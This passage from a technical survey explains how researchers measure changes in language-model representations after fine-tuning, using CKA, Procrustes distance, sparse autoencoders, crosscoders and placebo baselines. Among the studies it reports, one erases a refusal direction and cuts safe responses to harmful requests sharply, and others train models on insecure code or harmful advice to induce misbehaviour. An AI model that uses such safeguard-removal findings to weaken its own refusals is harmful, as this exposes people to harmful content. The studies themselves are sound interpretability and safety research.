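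Like the frozen probe, the model's later layers have weights that respond to particular directions, so rotating the activations would disrupt those layers unless training also adjusted their weights to match. A CKA near 1 is therefore weak evidence that fine-tuning left a layer working as before.

Comparing ‖X − Y‖ with and without the best rotation, after centering and normalizing X and Y, can separate rotation from other changes. In the example, the distance is 1.41 without rotation and 0 with it, so rotation explains the whole change. If the two distances are nearly equal, rotation explains little of the change. This comparison needs many inputs, because a rotation in thousands of dimensions can also fit noise.

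### Testing the measures against function

Different measures can lead to opposite conclusions about the same networks. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (Ding, Denain and Steinhardt, 2021) proposed a way to choose between them. A good measure should respond to changes that affect what a network can do (sensitivity) and should not respond to changes that have no such effect (specificity).

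The specificity test compared versions of BERT that differed only in their random initialization. Such models behave similarly, so their corresponding layers should look alike. According to projection-weighted CCA, however, layer 7 of one model was farther from layer 7 of another than from any other layer of its own model. CKA did better and could distinguish layer 7 of the other model from layers 4 and 10 of the first. Procrustes distance could distinguish differences between layers from random variation only when the layers were four or five apart.

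Ding and colleagues tested the sensitivity of similarity measures by deleting principal components from the activations in BERT's last layer. Principal components are perpendicular directions ordered by how much the activations vary along them, and the researchers deleted those with the least variation first. After each deletion, they refitted a linear probe to identify the sentiment of film reviews. The probe's accuracy was 80% before any deletions, and chance was 50%. They counted a change as detectable once a measure gave a larger distance between the reduced and original activations than between the activations of two models with different random starting points.

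| Measure | Components deleted before the change was detectable | Probe accuracy by then |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 97% | 63% |
| Procrustes distance | about 85% | 70% |
| Projection-weighted CCA | about 55% | 75% |

CKA thus detected a change only after the probe had lost more than half of its advantage over chance. The threshold is high, though, because separately trained models differ far more than a model and its fine-tuned version usually do. All three measures would detect a change sooner with a smaller baseline.

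CKA is so insensitive here because, when two sets of activations vary along the same directions but by different amounts, it depends on products of their variances, so the largest variances dominate. Suppose activations have a standard deviation of 10 along one direction and 1 along each of 100 others. Deleting the other 100 directions removes half the total variance, but the CKA between the original and remaining activations is still 100/√(100² + 100) = 0.995. The Procrustes distance between them is 0.77, on a scale from 0 to 1.41.

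The researchers also ran a broader test with 30,480 comparisons. In each group of representations, they took the best-performing one as a reference and calculated its distance from each of the others. They then checked whether a larger distance went with a larger difference in performance. The table gives some of the rank correlations for language models, where 1 would mean that the orderings by distance and by performance difference matched exactly.

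| What varied | Performance measure | Procrustes | CKA | Projection-weighted CCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer and pretraining seed | Sentiment probe | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Deleted components and pretraining seed | Sentiment probe | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Fine-tuning seed | Accuracy on sentence pairs with misleading word overlap | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Accuracy on antonyms | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
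| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Accuracy on numerical reasoning | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.03 |

Procrustes distance was the most consistent measure, usually close to the best and rarely far behind. The comparison of fine-tuning seeds is the most relevant to interventions, because all 100 models came from the same pretrained BERT. Their accuracy on the misleading sentence pairs ranged from 0 to nearly 60%, and activations on ordinary sentences partly predicted it. In the last two rows, none of the measures predicted much. A score computed from whole sets of activations can therefore be informative about some abilities but nearly useless for others.

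*ReSi*, a benchmark by Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2024), extends this approach to 24 similarity measures, 14 network architectures and seven datasets of text, images and graphs. Two of its six tests check whether representational differences track differences in accuracy or in individual predictions. The other four use known differences to check whether a measure can distinguish models trained on different proportions of random labels, on different shortcuts (added clues that give away the label) or on different amounts of altered data, and whether layers score as less similar when they are farther apart. Klabunde and colleagues note that there is no general ground truth for similarity, because models can differ in many ways. The shortcut test comes closest to checking whether an intervention made a model rely on different information, so it would be a sensible guide to choosing a measure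 for that purpose.

### Low CKA without a change in function

CKA can also fall sharply when function stays the same. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022) demonstrated this in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*. They took an image classifier's last-layer activations for 10,000 images and moved those for one class away from the rest, without crossing the boundaries between classes. CKA between the original and altered activations quickly fell to nearly 0, yet the same linear classifier labelled more than 90% of both sets correctly.

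A single input can have this effect if its activation moves far enough. Suppose 10,000 activations vary equally along 100 perpendicular directions. According to the formula Davari and colleagues derived, moving one activation farther away brings CKA down toward √100/10,000 = 0.001, even though the other 9,999 don't move. Moving it by 32 times the typical activation length lowers CKA only to about 0.67. But some language models have activations with coordinates in the thousands, so researchers should check for extreme activations before they interpret a low score.

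In another experiment, the team retrained an image network to produce chosen CKA scores between its layers while keeping its outputs the same. They could make all layers look alike or all look different, and accuracy fell only from 85.9% to about 85.4%. They also made the grid of scores resemble a Christmas tree and a carrot. When they made all layers look alike, the network moved its activations for a group of images from one class far from the rest, much as in their theory.

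The experiment shows that neither a high nor a low CKA score guarantees anything about function. It doesn't show that ordinary training distorts CKA this much, because the researchers searched for these solutions. Davari and colleagues recommend using several measures together, including simpler ones such as Procrustes distance.

### Too few inputs

Ordinary CKA is biased upward when there are few inputs relative to the model's width. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, cite an approximation for unrelated random data. If both sets have d coordinates and there are n inputs, it simplifies to

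CKA ≈ d / (d + n + 1)

For 4,096 coordinates and 1,000 inputs, this gives 0.80. With 100 inputs it gives 0.98, and with 100,000 it gives 0.04. A fine-tuned model that kept nothing of its original activations could therefore score 0.80 with 1,000 inputs, so a score of 0.95 would be much weaker evidence of similarity than it seems. Real activations vary mostly along fewer directions, which makes the bias smaller. If they varied equally along only 100 directions, unrelated data would score 0.09 with 1,000 inputs.

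The bias arises because the tables of dot products include each input's product with itself. In high dimensions, these products are large in both tables even if the two sets of activations are unrelated. Debiased CKA removes them and adjusts the centering to match. It can range from −1 to 1 and averages about 0 for unrelated data.

Murphy and colleagues compared brain scans of people looking at 720 images with an image network's activations for the same images. Ordinary CKA was only slightly higher for correctly paired scans than for scans shuffled so they no longer matched the images. Debiased CKA was near zero for shuffled scans and positive for correctly paired ones in early visual areas. Debiasing takes almost no extra work, so there is little reason to report only ordinary CKA.

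### Comparing a score with shuffled inputs

Shuffling can provide a baseline for any similarity measure. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, turn it into a statistical test. They keep the rows of one matrix in place, shuffle the rows of the other and recalculate the score, and repeat this K times. The p-value is

p = (1 + number of shuffled scores at least as high as the real one) / (K + 1)

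They also calculate a calibrated score, which is 0 if the real score is below a threshold set by the shuffled scores and 1 for a perfect match. For example, with a threshold of 0.80 and linear rescaling, a real score of 0.95 becomes a calibrated score of 0.75.

The method also corrects for searching through layers. Two models with 32 layers each have 1,024 pairs of layers, and the best match among so many will look good by chance. Gröger and colleagues therefore also find the best match in each shuffled comparison and use these best matches as the baseline.

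One claim is that networks become more alike as they grow, even if some process images and others text. Calibration removed most of this trend from whole-activation measures such as CKA. The models still matched on which inputs were each other's nearest neighbours, but not on how far apart those neighbours were.

This test is much less useful for comparing a model with its own fine-tuned version. Shuffling shows what the score would be if the two sets of activations were unrelated, but we already know that a fine-tuned model is related to its parent. Suppose activations vary equally along 100 directions, and fine-tuning replaces 96% of the variance with unrelated variation. With 1,000 inputs, ordinary CKA would be about 0.13, which is still more than 20 standard deviations above the shuffled average of about 0.09. With 999 shuffles, the p-value would almost certainly be 0.001, the lowest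 possible, and it would be the same if fine-tuning had changed nothing.

Passing the test therefore doesn't show that an intervention preserved much. The test also can't show whether the intervention changed more than expected, which requires a placebo intervention as the baseline, meaning a change of similar size or form that lacks the feature under study.

### Reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning

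*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) used a measure related to CKA to compare supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on answers from an outside source, while the reinforcement learning in this study rewarded correct answers that the model had generated itself. Both methods could teach Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct new tasks, but reinforcement learning did less damage to its other abilities.

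To see whether the model's representations showed the same difference, the researchers compared models that had reached similar accuracy on the new task, using random Wikipedia paragraphs unrelated to that task. Their measure, CKNNA, is calculated like CKA but counts only pairs of inputs that are among each other's nearest neighbours both before and after training. Similarity to the original model was 0.94 after reinforcement learning and 0.56 after supervised fine-tuning. These scores can't be compared directly with ordinary CKA scores, because CKNNA depends on local relationships. CKNNA also ignores rotation, so the activations may have rotated even where the score was 0.94.

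The result fits the idea that supervised fine-tuning causes more forgetting because it disturbs representations more, but other evidence from the same study weakens that explanation. In a small network trained on images of digits and clothing, the average distance that activations moved predicted forgetting only moderately well, with an R² of 0.52 to 0.55. Training methods that moved activations by the same amount caused different amounts of forgetting. The change in the model's output probabilities on the new task predicted forgetting much better, with an R² of 0.96. Shenfeld and colleagues didn't test CKNNA as a predictor of forgetting, so it might do better than average distance.

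### Where in the network the change occurs

Calculating a similarity score at every layer gives a depth profile. In *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning*, Billa (2026) did this for 240 training runs of 15 language models with 110 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Billa ran 290 inputs through each model before and after training, averaged the activations over tokens, and measured Procrustes distance and 1 − CKA at seven depths. The slope of a straight line fitted to the seven values is positive if change tends to increase toward the output.

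The slope was positive in 189 of the 190 runs with ordinary training in the main set of models. It was often steeper when the new training objective was further from the original one. These three runs show how much the details can vary:

| Model and training objective | Measure | 10% depth | 25% | 40% | 60% | 75% | 90% | Final layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, predicting hidden words | Procrustes | 0.066 | 0.098 | 0.113 | 0.151 | 0.205 | 0.243 | 0.330 |
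| | 1 − CKA | 0.003 | 0.006 | 0.008 | 0.016 | 0.035 | 0.047 | 0.089 |
| OPT-125m, predicting the next word | Procrustes | 0.007 | 0.022 | 0.023 | 0.038 | 0.057 | 0.075 | 0.278 |
| | 1 − CKA | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.081 |
| Pythia-160m, telling sentences apart | Procrustes | 0.132 | 0.979 | 1.18 | 1.17 | 1.17 | 1.14 | 0.571 |
| | 1 − CKA | 0.019 | 0.859 | 0.919 | 0.911 | 0.916 | 0.912 | 0.351 |

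In OPT-125m, CKA detected no change before the final layer, which seems to account for 100% of it. Procrustes distance increased steadily through the earlier layers, and the final layer accounted for only 56% of the total across the seven depths. CKA's insensitivity to low-variance directions probably explains much of the difference. Billa concludes from the CKA scores that nearly all the change in OPT and GPT-2 occurs in the final layer, but that conclusion depends heavily on the choice of measure.

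A positive slope doesn't mean that the last layer changed most. In Pythia-160m, the middle layers changed about twice as much as the final layer by Procrustes distance, but the slope was still positive because the value at 10% depth was very low.

Both measures ignore rotation, so the total change may be larger than these profiles suggest. The number of inputs is also low for models at least 768 coordinates wide, so small-sample bias may hide some of the change, possibly more at some layers than at others.

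A positive slope could reflect larger weight updates in later layers, which are closer to the output where training measures the error. To test this, Billa rescaled the updates after every training step so that each layer's weights changed by 0.1% of their length. In small models whose attention and multilayer perceptron work one after the other, the slope remained positive in 10 of 12 cases. In small models where both parts process the same input in parallel, it remained clearly positive in only 2 of 8. Larger updates in later layers therefore explain the positive slope in some models but not in others.

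The difference between the two designs didn't hold in larger models trained to predict the next word. With equal updates, the slope was 0.10 for OPT-1.3B, which has the sequential design, and 0.27 for Pythia-1.4B, which has the parallel one. The slopes for their smaller versions were 0.30 for OPT and 0.00 for Pythia.

Equal updates don't make the layers fully comparable, because activations at a late layer also contain the changes that earlier layers added to the residual stream. A depth profile therefore shows where the activations differ, which may be well after the layer whose weights caused the difference. The runs didn't include instruction tuning or reinforcement learning from human feedback, so chat models could have different profiles.

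## Changes in individual features

Whole-activation scores measure how much an activation changed, but not which properties changed. To find these properties without choosing them in advance, researchers use a sparse autoencoder, which is trained to express an activation as a sum of a few features from a list of thousands. Many of these features respond to something a person can name, such as apologies or Python code.

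### How a fixed dictionary works

A sparse autoencoder has two parts. The encoder computes a score for every feature and sets low scores to zero, which gives each feature an activity z that is never negative. The decoder then adds up the features' directions, each multiplied by its activity:

ĥ = z₁w₁ + z₂w₂ + … + zₘwₘ + c

Here ĥ is the reconstruction of the activation h, each w is a feature's direction, and c is a constant. Training makes ĥ close to h while keeping most activities at zero. In one common design, a feature is active only if its score exceeds a threshold learned for that feature. In another, called TopK, only the features with the k highest scores are active, for example the top 32.

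Two dictionaries trained separately are hard to compare. Feature 4,974 in one has no connection to feature 4,974 in the other, and matching features by direction often fails too. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that about 70% of features differ between dictionaries trained on the same model and data but with different random initializations. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) reports that the features unique to one dictionary are often interpretable, so any single dictionary misses some interpretable features.

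Researchers therefore train one dictionary before the intervention, freeze it, and use it to encode the activations from before and after, so that each feature stands for the same direction both times. However, a dictionary trained only on the old model may have no feature for something the new model has learned. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) instead trained one dictionary on activations pooled from a model and its later checkpoints.

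### Four measures of feature change

Let zᵢ be the list of feature activities for input i before the intervention and z′ᵢ the list afterwards. The latent cosine is the per-input cosine applied to these lists instead of to the activations:

latent cosine = mean of cos(zᵢ, z′ᵢ)

It lies between 0 and 1, because activities are never negative, and it depends mostly on the most active features.

The flip rate is the average number of features per input that the intervention switches on or off. It tends to be higher when more features are active, so it is harder to compare across dictionaries than the overlap, which is the number of features active both before and after the intervention divided by the number active at least once. If ten features are active before and ten after, and five are the same, there are ten flips and the overlap is 5/15, or 0.33.

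A feature's firing frequency is the share of inputs on which it is active. This share can stay at 2% even if the feature fires on recipes before fine-tuning and on poems afterwards. Researchers also track the change in a feature's mean activity. Increases and decreases cancel in this mean, so *From Weights to Features* (2026) averages the absolute changes instead.

The last measure, the main components of the displacement matrix, doesn't need a dictionary. Each row of the matrix is one displacement minus the mean displacement. Singular value decomposition of this matrix finds the perpendicular directions along which the displacements vary most. If the singular values are σ₁, σ₂ and so on, component i accounts for σᵢ² / Σσⱼ² of the variance. With singular values of 3, 1 and 1, the first component accounts for 9/11, or 82%. A dictionary can help interpret a component, because some features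 may have directions close to it.

### High raw cosine, low latent cosine

Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, applied these measures to Gemma 3 1B, whose activations have 1,152 coordinates. Chopra fine-tuned the chat version separately on four tasks and encoded the activations with a frozen dictionary of 262,144 features. The tasks were judging whether one sentence follows from another (MultiNLI), school maths problems (GSM8K), refusing harmful requests (WildJailbreak) and writing structured calls to software tools. The last had only 50 training examples, and the others had 2,000 each. These are the average cosines between activations before and after training, on 100 test examples per task (13 for tool calling):

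| Task | Layer 7, raw | Layer 7, latent | Layer 13, raw | Layer 13, latent | Layer 22, raw | Layer 22, latent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | 0.996 | 0.874 | 0.992 | 0.830 | 0.960 | 0.557 |
| GSM8K | 0.996 | 0.894 | 0.993 | 0.909 | 0.968 | 0.708 |
| WildJailbreak | 0.998 | 0.898 | 0.996 | 0.883 | 0.980 | 0.707 |
| Tool calling | 0.999 | 0.949 | 0.995 | 0.957 | 0.976 | 0.873 |

The raw cosine never fell below 0.960, while the latent cosine fell as low as 0.557. Chopra concludes that the activations appear stable even though their meaning changes greatly.

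The variance of the displacements was also more concentrated in the early layer. A single component accounted for 68% to 89% of it at layer 7, depending on the task, and 17% to 33% at layer 22.

To see which features these components affect, Chopra moved the original activations one standard deviation along each component and counted the resulting flips. These flips come from simulated movements, not from comparing the two models directly. For each component that caused unusually many flips, Chopra took the ten features that flipped most often, and a language model sorted them into categories by their descriptions. After training on MultiNLI, 40% of the flipped features at layer 22 (only four of ten) concerned computer code, which has nothing to do with the task.

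The same procedure undermines one of the paper's main claims, that safety training mostly changes early layers. The paper bases this claim on WildJailbreak having 30 flipped features at layer 7 and 10 at layer 22. But the method takes ten features per unusual component, so these totals only mean that layer 7 had three such components and layer 22 had one. The latent cosines suggest the opposite of the claim, since by that measure safety training changed layer 7 much less than layer 22, and slightly less than the other two 2,000-example tasks changed layer 7.

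### How thresholds amplify small movements

The gap between raw and latent cosines may simply result from thresholding. A feature just above its threshold switches off completely if its score drops slightly, so a small change in the raw representation can cause a large change in the list of feature activities.

Suppose 15 features have perpendicular directions and a threshold of 1. Ten are active with a score of 1.1, and five are inactive with a score of 0.9. An intervention lowers five of the active features to 0.9 and raises the five inactive ones to 1.1. No score changes by more than 0.2, and the raw cosine is 0.988. But only five features are active both before and after the intervention, so the latent cosine is 0.5. If the activation also has a component of length 10 that stays the same, the raw cosine rises to 0.998, while the latent cosine can still be 0.5.

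Such large components are common. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* reports that 70% to 99.9% of the variance in middle layers lies along one direction.

Several experiments suggest that features are this sensitive. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026) found that features in TopK dictionaries stop activating when someone rewords a text without changing its meaning. These failures were concentrated in rare features and could be predicted from how close a feature's score was to the TopK cutoff.

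In *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization*, Duan (2026) tested the effect of rounding a model's weights, an intervention that isn't aimed at any concept. Duan correlated each feature's activity before and after rounding across 500,000 tokens, and counted a feature as surviving if the correlation was above 0.9. When Duan rounded the weights of Gemma 2 2B to 6 bits, only 51.3% of active features survived, although none had a correlation below 0.5. Perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts text, changed by no more than 4%. Survival was 5% in the quarter of features with the lowest peak activity and 92% in the quarter with the highest, as one would expect if weak features are easily disturbed.

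Deleting the smallest weights instead damaged largely the same features, with a rank correlation of 0.98 between the two kinds of damage. Some of the features that changed most after fine-tuning may therefore have done so because they are fragile.

Thresholds may not explain everything in Chopra's results. At layer 22, raw activations changed slightly more after training on tool calling than on WildJailbreak (raw cosines of 0.976 and 0.980), but feature activations changed much less (latent cosines of 0.873 and 0.707). So a lower raw cosine doesn't always come with a lower latent cosine. Thresholds could still explain the difference, though, because each task had its own test texts, and some texts may put more features near their thresholds than others.

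### Whether the dictionary still fits

A low latent cosine could also mean that the old dictionary describes the new activations poorly. Chopra correctly argues that any change in a frozen dictionary's output must reflect a change in the model, but the dictionary's features may no longer describe the model well. Researchers usually check this with the unexplained variance, which is the total squared reconstruction error divided by the total squared distance of the activations from their mean. If it rises sharply after the intervention, changes in individual features are hard to interpret.

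Du and colleagues ran this check on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct during reinforcement learning on maths problems. The overlap between the original and current active features fell from 1 to 0.716, while unexplained variance rose only from 0.521 to 0.539. The dictionary's worsening fit therefore can't account for much of the change in active features. But the dictionary left about half the variance unexplained throughout, so it could have missed other changes.

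### A random displacement of equal length

Researchers can test whether fine-tuning disturbs features more than a random movement of the same size would. For each token, they draw a random direction, scale it to the length of the real displacement δᵢ, add it to the original activation hᵢ, and encode the result. If the latent cosine is again about 0.56, the low value reflects the dictionary's sensitivity to movements of that size. If it is 0.9, fine-tuning moved activations in directions that particularly affect the features. Chopra's method doesn't include this control, so the fall to 0.557 isn't yet evidence of an unusually large change in meaning.

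In *From Perturbation Sensitivity to Sparse Autoencoder Feature Interpretation* (2026), features in models of electrical brain recordings seemed to respond especially to the removal of alpha waves, a type of brain rhythm. Much of this preference disappeared when the removal was compared with control changes that distorted the recordings by the same amount.

A completely random direction may be too easy a comparison. It spreads the movement over all 1,152 coordinates, so a displacement of 28% of the activation's length (a raw cosine of 0.96) typically changes the score along any one direction by only about 0.8% of the activation's length. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* raises a related concern, that random vectors may fall in directions the model hardly uses. Its control vectors are differences between the model's activations at two random token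 positions. Such differences, rescaled to the length of δᵢ, would be a stricter control here too.

### Old features that fire differently

If fine-tuning changes which features are active, it may be creating new features or using old ones differently. Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) argue for the second explanation in *Feature Drift*. They trained dictionaries on the base versions of six Gemma, Llama and Qwen models and applied them to the chat versions. Unexplained variance rose by about 5% when they switched from web text to chat conversations, and by another 2% to 3% when they switched from the base model to the chat model. The base-model dictionaries were only about 9% worse than new ones trained on the chat models.

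The activations might simply have been too similar for the dictionaries to fail. To rule this out, Galichin and colleagues selected the tokens with a raw cosine below 0.9, which were about 13% to 17% of the total. On these tokens, the overlap between active features was only 0.1 to 0.5. They also calculated an explained ratio:

explained ratio = ‖h′ − ĥ′‖² / ‖h′ − h‖²

where ĥ′ is the dictionary's reconstruction of the new activation h′. The ratio was 0.3 to 0.7, so the reconstruction was closer to the new activation than the old activation was.

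This test is fairly easy to pass on tokens chosen for their large changes in activation. If two activations have equal length and a cosine of 0.8, their squared distance is 40% of their squared length. A dictionary with an error of 20% of the squared length would then score 0.5. The low overlap also lacks a comparison with random displacements of equal length.

Their experiment on refusal is stronger evidence. In Gemma 2 2B, they found the 64 features whose activity increased most from harmless to harmful prompts, separately in the base and chat models. Only five features were on both lists. They then combined the features in each list to approximate the chat model's refusal direction. Erasing the approximation built from the chat model's list cut the share of safe responses to harmful requests from 100% to about 10%, while erasing the one built from the base model's list cut it to about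 70%. On harmless prompts, the model refused about half the time when they added the first approximation and less than 5% of the time when they added the second.

The base model's dictionary was not trained on the chat model, so directions it already contained can control much of refusal. Its best approximation had a cosine of 0.51 with the refusal direction, well above the roughly 0.17 expected from 64 random directions. But the approximation accounts for only 26% of the direction's squared length, so part of the direction may be new. The base model's prompts also had no chat template, so some of the difference between the two lists may come from the format.

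Reinforcement learning seems to reuse old features too. Du and colleagues found that most of the change was in about ten of 12,288 features. The features that became more active responded to arithmetic symbols, paragraph breaks and mathematical formatting. Adding these features' directions to the original model raised the share of answers that were correct and in the required format from 5% to 19%, compared with 17.5% after reinforcement learning. When format didn't count, accuracy was 27.5% originally, 33% with the added directions and 31% after reinforcement learning, but these differences are small enough to be due to chance. *SAE as a Crystal Ball* (2026) likewise found that fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on maths mainly affected a small subset of features.

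### Crosscoders and false "new" features

A crosscoder is a dictionary trained on two models at once, so it can include features that only one of them uses. For each input, it computes a single activity fⱼ for feature j from both models' activations. It then reconstructs each model's activation with a separate set of directions:

h ≈ Σ fⱼdⱼ + b and h′ ≈ Σ fⱼd′ⱼ + b′

If a feature helps to reconstruct only the new model, its direction dⱼ for the old model should shrink to zero. The relative-norm score measures this:

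score = ½ × (1 + (‖d′ⱼ‖ − ‖dⱼ‖) / max(‖d′ⱼ‖, ‖dⱼ‖))

A score of 0.5 means the two directions are equally long, and a score of 1 means the feature has no direction in the old model. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, classify features with scores of 0.9 to 1 as belonging only to the new model, 0.4 to 0.6 as shared, and 0 to 0.1 as belonging only to the old model.

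They found that the standard training method produces false "new" features. To keep activations sparse, it adds an L1 penalty of fⱼ(‖dⱼ‖ + ‖d′ⱼ‖) for each feature. The penalty can erase a weak but real direction in the old model. Suppose a concept contributes 2 to the new model's activation and 0.5 to the old one's, and fⱼ is 1. With a penalty weight of 1, the training loss is lowest when d′ⱼ has length 1.5 and dⱼ has length 0. The score is then 1, compared with 0.875 without the penalty.

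The crosscoder can also split one shared concept into two features, one for each model. The penalty is the same because it adds the two lengths together whether they belong to one feature or two. Minder and colleagues found pairs of supposedly model-specific features that pointed in exactly the same direction.

To detect such errors, they measure how well a "new" feature explains the old model's activations. They find the multiple β of the feature's contribution fⱼd′ⱼ that best fits the old activations, and the multiple β′ that best fits the new ones. A ratio β/β′ near 0 means that the feature is specific to the new model, and a ratio near 1 means that both models have it. The same test reveals erased directions when applied to the crosscoder's reconstruction errors, and split concepts when applied to its reconstructions.

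The proposed fix is a training method called BatchTopK. It keeps only a fixed number of the strongest activations in each batch of inputs, so it needs no penalty on the lengths of the directions. It also discourages splitting a concept in two, because the halves would take up two of the limited places.

Minder and colleagues compared the methods on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. Most of the 3,176 features that the L1 crosscoder marked as new failed their tests, while most of those from BatchTopK passed. They then added features to the base model's activations, ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers, and measured how much closer the predictions came to the chat model's. Of the 3,176 BatchTopK features with the highest relative-norm scores, adding the top half closed 50% of the gap near the start of a response, and adding the bottom half closed 6%. With the L1 crosscoder,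 features with higher scores did not close more of the gap.

Even the better crosscoder captures only part of the change. Adding all its features closed 78% of the gap near the start of responses but only 59% over whole responses, where the part it failed to reconstruct mattered at least as much. About 40% of its chat-only features fired mainly on chat-template tokens. Crosscoders also use the same activity fⱼ for both models, so they can't distinguish a new feature from an old one that fires on different inputs. They therefore can't be used to determine whether refusal features are new or, as Galichin and colleagues argue, repurposed.

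### What unrelated text reveals about narrow fine-tuning

Averaging displacements requires no threshold or dictionary, and it can reveal what a model learned. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* tested this on 33 models, each fine-tuned for one narrow purpose, using the average displacement at each of the first five tokens of unrelated web text. To turn a displacement into words, the researchers inserted it into a prompt that leads the model to repeat a token, and recorded which tokens the model then predicted. On average, 20% to 80% of the top 20 tokens related to the fine-tuning data, depending on the model and type of training. In a model that expressed a preference for cats after training only on sequences of numbers, the top tokens included "cat" and "kitty".

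The researchers gave these tokens, along with samples of steered text, to an AI agent based on GPT-5. With five questions to each model, the agent identified the general purpose of the fine-tuning in 91% of cases. An agent without this information did so in 39% of cases, even with 50 questions. The two agents identified more specific details in 30% and 1% of cases, respectively.

The probable cause is overfitting. The training documents all share a topic, so a model can improve its predictions by representing that topic all the time. To test this, the researchers replaced the part of the fine-tuned model's activation that lies along the average displacement with the corresponding part from the original model. Predictions on the fine-tuning data got worse in all three models. Predictions on unrelated text improved in the Qwen and Llama models but got slightly worse in Gemma, where the control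 replacements were also disruptive.

Adding one unrelated web document to the training data for every ten fine-tuning documents weakened the trace substantially, and in Llama 3.2 1B it fell to the level of the baselines. With equal amounts of both, no agent could reliably identify even the general topic. But the models, especially Llama, also learned the false facts in the fine-tuning documents less fully, so part of the weakening may reflect weaker learning. Ordinary chat training, which covers many topics, left little or no readable trace despite its large effect on behaviour.

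## Separating a real shift from background change

Almost any intervention moves a model's activations, even one that teaches the model nothing relevant. A displacement or a rotated direction therefore means little until researchers compare it with the change they would have seen anyway. They can use several baselines, and each can rule out a different explanation.

| Baseline | Explanation it can rule out | What it leaves open |
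|---|---|---|
| Rerun the unchanged model | Rounding errors and random sampling | Whether any intervention would have the same effect |
| Train again with another random seed | An accident of one training run | Whether other training data would have the same effect |
| Fine-tune on other data | Effects of fine-tuning in general | Which difference between the datasets matters |
| Add a random direction of equal length | Effects of any disturbance of that size | Whether other meaningful directions would do the same |
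| Pad the prompt to equal length | Effects of a longer prompt | Effects of the padding's own wording |

### Reruns, new seeds and placebos

The same model can produce slightly different activations for the same text. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so the order of the steps affects the result, and that order can depend on how many requests the computer handles at once. Thinking Machines, quoted in Willison (2025), says this dependence is the main reason language-model services can give different answers to identical requests. The differences are usually tiny for a fixed text, but they can change a generated word, after which the two runs contain different texts. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that accuracy varied significantly between settings when models used BFloat16, a common 16-bit number format.

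Random sampling adds more variation. *Does a Learned Corrector Beat a Simple Retreat?* (2026) ran an unchanged robot-control model three times from the same starting conditions, and the outcomes differed in 39% to 60% of cases. Many failures became successes when the model was simply rerun, so the study subtracted the rate at which this happened from the success rate of its intervention.

Repeating the training with different seeds shows whether a shift depends on one unusual run. In *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change*, Ciaperoni, Pappalardo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on harmful medical advice and counted how often it recommended urgent care in 93 emergencies. The rate fell from 29.0% to 10.8%, and runs with three different seeds all ended between 8.6% and 10.8%. To check whether any medical training would lower the rate, they also trained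 a placebo model on correct advice with the same settings, and its rate rose to 36.6%.

Training on control data can also change a model's behaviour. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) studied training data that makes models misbehave, and paired nearly every dataset with a control that had the same prompts and format but different answers. The average shift in misbehaviour across 104 control models was −0.023, close to zero. But one model, trained on secure code as a control for insecure code, shifted by 0.275, while no other control exceeded 0.090. Part of the apparent effect of insecure code on that model may therefore come from training on any kind of code.

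For steering, the usual control is a random direction of equal length. *PRISM* (2026) uses three and describes them as points of comparison, not as a significance test. Even if the real direction beats all three, the p-value is 1/4, and reaching 0.05 takes at least 19 random directions. Directions built from unrelated labels, like Tsatsos's controls, are a stricter test because activations usually vary more along them than along random directions.

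Researchers who copy activations from one run into another can also copy a run's activations back into the same run. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) recommends this as a check on the code, since it should change almost nothing.

A placebo prompt can be filler or an irrelevant instruction. *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) tested a reminder meant to stop models from seeing correlations that aren't there, and compared it with a placebo reminder of about the same length that only asked for a clear, well-formatted answer. The placebo changed sparse features less, or less consistently, than the real reminder.

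### Difference-in-differences

The simplest way to use a placebo is to subtract its shift from the real one. Suppose a target score rises by 1.2 standard deviations under the real intervention and by 0.5 under the placebo. The difference-in-differences estimate is

(M′ − M) under the real intervention − (M′ − M) under the placebo = 1.2 − 0.5 = 0.7

Whatever differs between the real intervention and the placebo accounts for 0.7 standard deviations of the shift. Both shifts must be measured in units of the same standard deviation, preferably the one from before the intervention.

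The method comes from economics. *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (Roth, Sant'Anna and colleagues, 2022) explains that it depends on an assumption called parallel trends, which is that without the treatment, the treated group would have changed by as much, on average, as the comparison group did. In the example, this means assuming that the real intervention without the feature under study would also have raised the score by 0.5.

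If both interventions start from the same model and use the same inputs, the starting scores cancel, and the estimate is the difference between the two final scores. The starting score is still worth reporting because it shows which model changed. In Ciaperoni and colleagues' study, training on harmful advice lowered the urgent-care rate by 18.3 percentage points and training on correct advice raised it by 7.5, a difference of −25.8 points (95% interval −37.6 to −14.0). The difference is larger than the 18.3-point fall because the placebo model, trained on correct advice, moved in the opposite direction. The estimate therefore compares harmful advice with correct advice. Comparing harmful advice with no medical advice would require a placebo trained on unrelated data.

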